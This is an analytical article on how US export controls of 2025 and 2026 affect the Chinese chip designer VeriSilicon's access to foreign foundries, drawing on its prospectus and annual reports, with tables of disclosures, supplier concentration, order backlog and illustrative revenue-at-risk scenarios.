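*美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (顾昭玮, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Caixin, reports that several Chinese AI chip companies were still using Samsung and TSMC before the halt. A source told Reuters that some had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until the rule took effect, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements under which TSMC made the chips. 顾昭玮 expects the rule to hurt Chinese developers of AI models but benefit domestic chip factories and equipment makers, which may pick up some of the displaced orders.

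China's government has warned the United States of retaliation over the new restrictions, The Straits Times reports.

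## What VeriSilicon has told investors about the controls

The US rules of 2025 and 2026 restrict VeriSilicon mainly through its foundries, but its annual reports contain no separate warning about losing access to them. The warnings they do contain hardly changed between the reports for 2024 and 2025, while the company's order book more than doubled.

### The warnings in date order

In 2025 VeriSilicon raised 1.8 billion yuan by selling new shares. The prospectus, 芯原股份's *2023年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书* (2025), is dated April of that year, three months after the foundry due-diligence rule took effect. The special risks at the front include a list of events that could reduce earnings or prolong losses. Two of them, worsening trade protection and restricted supply of upstream materials, fit the US controls. The passage does not mention the United States or foundries, and it describes only possible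 harm.

VeriSilicon's 2024 annual report (芯原股份, *2024年年度报告*) mentions events of April 2025, so it too came out after the due-diligence rule. Its list of threats to earnings is almost the same as the prospectus's but lacks both of those items. The company probably drafted the prospectus more cautiously because investors would rely on it when buying new shares. No easing of the rules explains the difference.

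VeriSilicon published its next annual report in the first half of 2026 and repeated its warnings on the most relevant subjects word for word.

| Subject | Warning in the 2024 report | Change in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Trade restrictions | Continuing trade friction could hurt the business | None |
| Entity List | Two foreign subsidiaries could not sell products containing US-patented technology to listed companies | None |
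| US design software and circuits | The business would suffer if Synopsys and Cadence both stopped licensing to it | None |
| Foundries | No separate warning; only general mentions of scarce materials and changed supplier relationships | None |

VeriSilicon left these passages unchanged when it revised other parts of the risk section. For example, it added 4 nm to a list of advanced processes and replaced an old market forecast with a newer one.

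In a change that could matter more, VeriSilicon states in its 2025 report that it left out some information under the rules on state and commercial secrets. A year earlier, it had marked the same item "not applicable". It does not describe what it withheld. Both reports omit the names of its main suppliers and customers, so the new statement does not necessarily refer to them.

The latest of these documents, 芯原股份's *2026年半年度报告* (2026), came out on 17 August 2026. It renames the business lines, so "production services" is the same line that earlier reports called the "production business".

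### What the warnings leave out

VeriSilicon put its Entity List warning under intellectual property. The warning covers what the company's own subsidiaries may sell, and in it VeriSilicon predicts "a certain impact" on results. The company does not mention that foundries might have to stop making chips for a listed customer, or for VeriSilicon itself if BIS listed it with footnote 4. Because VeriSilicon gets nearly half its revenue from managing production, such a halt would probably do much more damage than losing some patented technology.

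The same passage describes the listing of mainland customers as a future possibility. BIS had listed several Chinese chip designers, including Biren and Moore Threads, before either annual report appeared. VeriSilicon does not disclose whether any of its past or present customers has been listed.

The trade warning has a different weakness. VeriSilicon attributes its exposure to its large share of revenue from outside mainland China, which is a reasonable guide to the risk of losing foreign customers but a poor one to the risk of losing access to foreign foundries. By that measure, the risk fell in 2025, when the share dropped from 37% to 33%. But if TSMC makes a chip for a customer in Hangzhou, the sale counts as domestic revenue and still depends on a foreign foundry.

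VeriSilicon names two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, as its main suppliers of chip-design software and ready-made circuits. It warns of the consequences if both stopped licensing to it because of political upheaval or another event beyond its control. It does not discuss a narrower restriction, such as one covering only the tools for the newest processes. That might be easier to survive, but it would affect the projects that bring in most of the design revenue.

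In its 2024 report, VeriSilicon presents foundries mainly as a strength, arguing that working with all the major ones protects it when production is tight. It has worked with most of them for more than 10 or 15 years. They reserve capacity for it based on past orders, and it can move that capacity between its customers. These arrangements help in a shortage, but they offer much less protection against a US rule that applies to TSMC and Samsung at the same time.

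### Has the company reported any actual harm?

The only past harm VeriSilicon describes in its trade warning is that protectionist measures by some countries have hurt the relevant Chinese industries. It does not claim there that the measures have hurt its own business. In the 2024 report, it also marked "not applicable" for the question of whether any event that year had seriously damaged its core competitiveness.

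VeriSilicon attributed a 20% fall in production revenue in 2024 to customers using up old stock after placing few orders in early 2023. In the prospectus, it blamed a rise in bad debts on the industry downturn, the wider economy and some customers that had got into difficulty "for specific reasons". It did not say what those reasons were. US restrictions might have contributed, but nothing in the passage indicates that they did.

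VeriSilicon's sales in mainland China fell by 20% in 2024, while its sales elsewhere rose by 64%. Mainland sales then grew by 46% in 2025, when the due-diligence rule was in force. That recovery fits VeriSilicon's explanation about old stock better than it fits damage from the controls. It doesn't rule out lost orders, because a company's accounts don't record projects that customers never started.

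### What the business figures show

VeriSilicon's exposure to a few suppliers and to advanced chips increased in 2025, as the two annual reports show.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from outside mainland China | 869 million yuan | 1,025 million yuan |
| Largest supplier's share of purchases | 18% | 28% |
| Two largest suppliers' share | 32% | 45% |
| Five largest suppliers' share | 67% | 68% |
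| Design projects at 14 nm or below | 28 of 85 | 36 of 104 |
| New production orders | 1,205 million yuan | 3,547 million yuan |
| All orders in hand at year-end | 2,406 million yuan | 5,075 million yuan |

The five largest suppliers' share of VeriSilicon's purchases, which investors usually look at first, barely changed in 2025, but purchases within that group shifted heavily towards the top. VeriSilicon bought 546 million yuan of goods and services from its largest supplier that year. It disclosed that only the fifth-largest supplier was new to the top five, so the largest must have been in the group in 2024, when no supplier sold VeriSilicon more than 214 million yuan. Purchases from that company therefore grew to at least two and a half times their 2024 level.

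The supplier is probably a foundry, since wafers make up much of what VeriSilicon buys, but the report does not identify the supplier's business. VeriSilicon's purchases also include design software, licensed circuits and packaging.

VeriSilicon now has more money tied up in production too. Its advance payments to suppliers, mainly for wafers, rose from 64 million to 467 million yuan during 2025. Over the same period, the money it had received or billed for work not yet booked as revenue rose from 607 million to 1,258 million yuan. If a foundry stopped shipping, VeriSilicon might have to recover its advances from suppliers while customers asked for their own payments back. How much it would lose depends on contract terms that it has not published.

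At the end of 2025, VeriSilicon had orders in hand worth 3.078 billion yuan for production, 1.662 billion for design and about 335 million for everything else. Nearly 60% of the total was for data processing, mainly cloud AI chips and licensed designs. Customers had placed more than 2.2 billion yuan of new production orders in the fourth quarter, so most of the production backlog was probably only a few months old, and the customers had ordered while the transistor-count route was still open.

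VeriSilicon continued to grow in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was 1.86 billion yuan, 91% more than a year earlier. In August it reported a larger backlog than at the end of 2025. These results are good evidence that the January 2025 rule did not stop the company's expansion, but they came before the November rule and do not show whether foundries will deliver the orders in that backlog.

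### What a backlog figure cannot show

VeriSilicon breaks down its design revenue by process node, but not its production revenue or backlog. This is a serious gap because the November rule covers chips based on their process. Chips at 14 nm or below, which the rule covers, brought in 78% of design revenue in 2025. The mix in production could be very different, since chips now in production come from designs finished in earlier years, and an older, cheaper chip may sell in far greater numbers.

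The label "data processing" also doesn't show whether the export controls affect the orders. It covers powerful AI processors, but VeriSilicon also sells video-conversion technology for data centres. Some of the orders are for licensed designs, which VeriSilicon can deliver as files without ordering any wafers.

A breakdown by foundry would separate orders that depend on TSMC or Samsung from those placed in mainland China. Investors need information about customers just as much, because two identical 5 nm chips could face different obstacles if one customer was on the Entity List, or if BIS had already classified one of the chips or licensed its shipment. Without these details, investors can see that the order book is large and weighted towards AI, but not how much of it foundries may lawfully ship.

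These documents also don't show how VeriSilicon has responded to the November rule, because the latest of them came out three months before it. An assurance like those from ASR Microelectronics and Rockchip would be useful only if it gave the share of VeriSilicon's production orders that already have a classification or licence.

### How much revenue could be at risk?

The calculations below use the production backlog of 3,078 million yuan at the end of 2025. The shares of the backlog that need licences are assumptions chosen to show the scale of the problem, not estimates.

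| Assumed share needing licences | Revenue at risk | Compared with total 2025 revenue | Gross profit at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 770 million yuan | 24% | 140 million yuan |
| A half | 1,539 million yuan | 49% | 279 million yuan |

The first figure is 3,078 × 0.25. The gross profit assumes the 18% margin that production earned in 2025. Because that margin is low, a stoppage would cut revenue much more than profit. But VeriSilicon says that most of the gross profit from production carries through to its net result, because the team that manages production need not grow with the orders. Losing 279 million yuan of gross profit could therefore increase a net loss like 2025's 528 million yuan by as much as half.

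Orders "at risk" are not necessarily lost. If half of the orders needed licences and BIS approved half of those, the result would be the same as in the first row. A delay would also cost less than a cancellation if the customer was willing to wait.

The year-end backlog is an imperfect starting point for assessing a November rule. VeriSilicon expected to turn more than 80% of it, over 4 billion yuan, into revenue within a year. Even if all revenue in the first half of 2026 had come from these orders, about 2.2 billion yuan would have been left for the second half. Some of that would have shipped before the rule took effect, while new orders were coming in. The backlog reported in August was larger, so the same percentages could now represent more money.

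Design orders are also at risk, though the effect would be slower. If the design backlog had the same mix as design revenue in 2025, about 1.3 billion yuan of it would be for chips at 14 nm or below. VeriSilicon's engineers can work on those chips without a foundry until tape-out, but a customer that doubts its chip can be made has little reason to keep paying for the design.

### Chiplets, older processes and mainland factories

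VeriSilicon's most expensive alternative is the chiplet, a small chip packaged with others to do the work of one large chip. The company planned to spend 1.09 billion yuan on chiplet designs for AI and cars, nearly all of it from the 2025 share sale. In its 2025 report, it argues that makers of large AI training chips have to split them into smaller ones, partly because of cost, manufacturing faults and supply.

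Chiplets could reduce the amount of advanced silicon in a product. A designer can put the fastest circuits on a new process and the rest on an older one that a mainland foundry might be able to offer. But splitting a processor does not exempt its advanced parts from the US rules, which apply to each part and to their combined score. VeriSilicon has proved its chiplet-to-chiplet connection circuits in silicon at 14 nm and 4 nm, both of which fall under the presumption.

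Chiplets also need advanced packaging. In the 2024 report, VeriSilicon said that packaging supply and cost might become problems. It planned to work with mainland packaging companies on a newer method that assembles chips on large panels, and promised that the result would be cheaper and more secure. The strategy section of the 2025 report still lists experience with panel packaging but no longer mentions the mainland partners. Secure packaging would not help if the foundry could not supply the chips.

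For some products, using an older process is a clearer way to avoid the presumption. VeriSilicon has worked on 45 chip projects that use a 22 nm process with flat transistors, and 36 of them have reached volume production. These chips are outside the presumption and suit connected devices that are idle most of the time and need to save power. VeriSilicon recommends three-dimensional transistors for servers and other machines that run heavy computations for long periods, so the 22 nm process is not suitable for the cloud AI chips that dominate the company's orders.

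The company also plans to put more effort into AI chips for phones, computers, glasses and toys. It cites commercial reasons for this, not export controls. Any of these chips made on an advanced process would still be subject to the presumption.

In the strategy sections of both annual reports, VeriSilicon does not name a mainland foundry that could take over advanced work from TSMC or Samsung. The most advanced SMIC process for which VeriSilicon lists its own connection circuits is 28 nm. The company does cite a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that mainland China's share of the world's capacity for older processes (28 nm and above) will rise from 29% to 33% by 2027. Moving a design to another foundry would also take time and money, because engineers would have to redesign and retest circuits that handle radio, sound or other continuous signals, which are built for a particular foundry's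 process.

VeriSilicon sees an opportunity in China's wish to depend less on foreign technology. Its 2025 report quotes a forecast by the consultancy IBS that Chinese companies will supply 63% of their home chip market by 2030, up from 38% in 2025. More Chinese chip designers could mean more buyers for VeriSilicon's licensed circuits, which earn far higher margins than production. VeriSilicon can collect a licence fee without finding a foundry, but it earns royalties only if the customer finds one.
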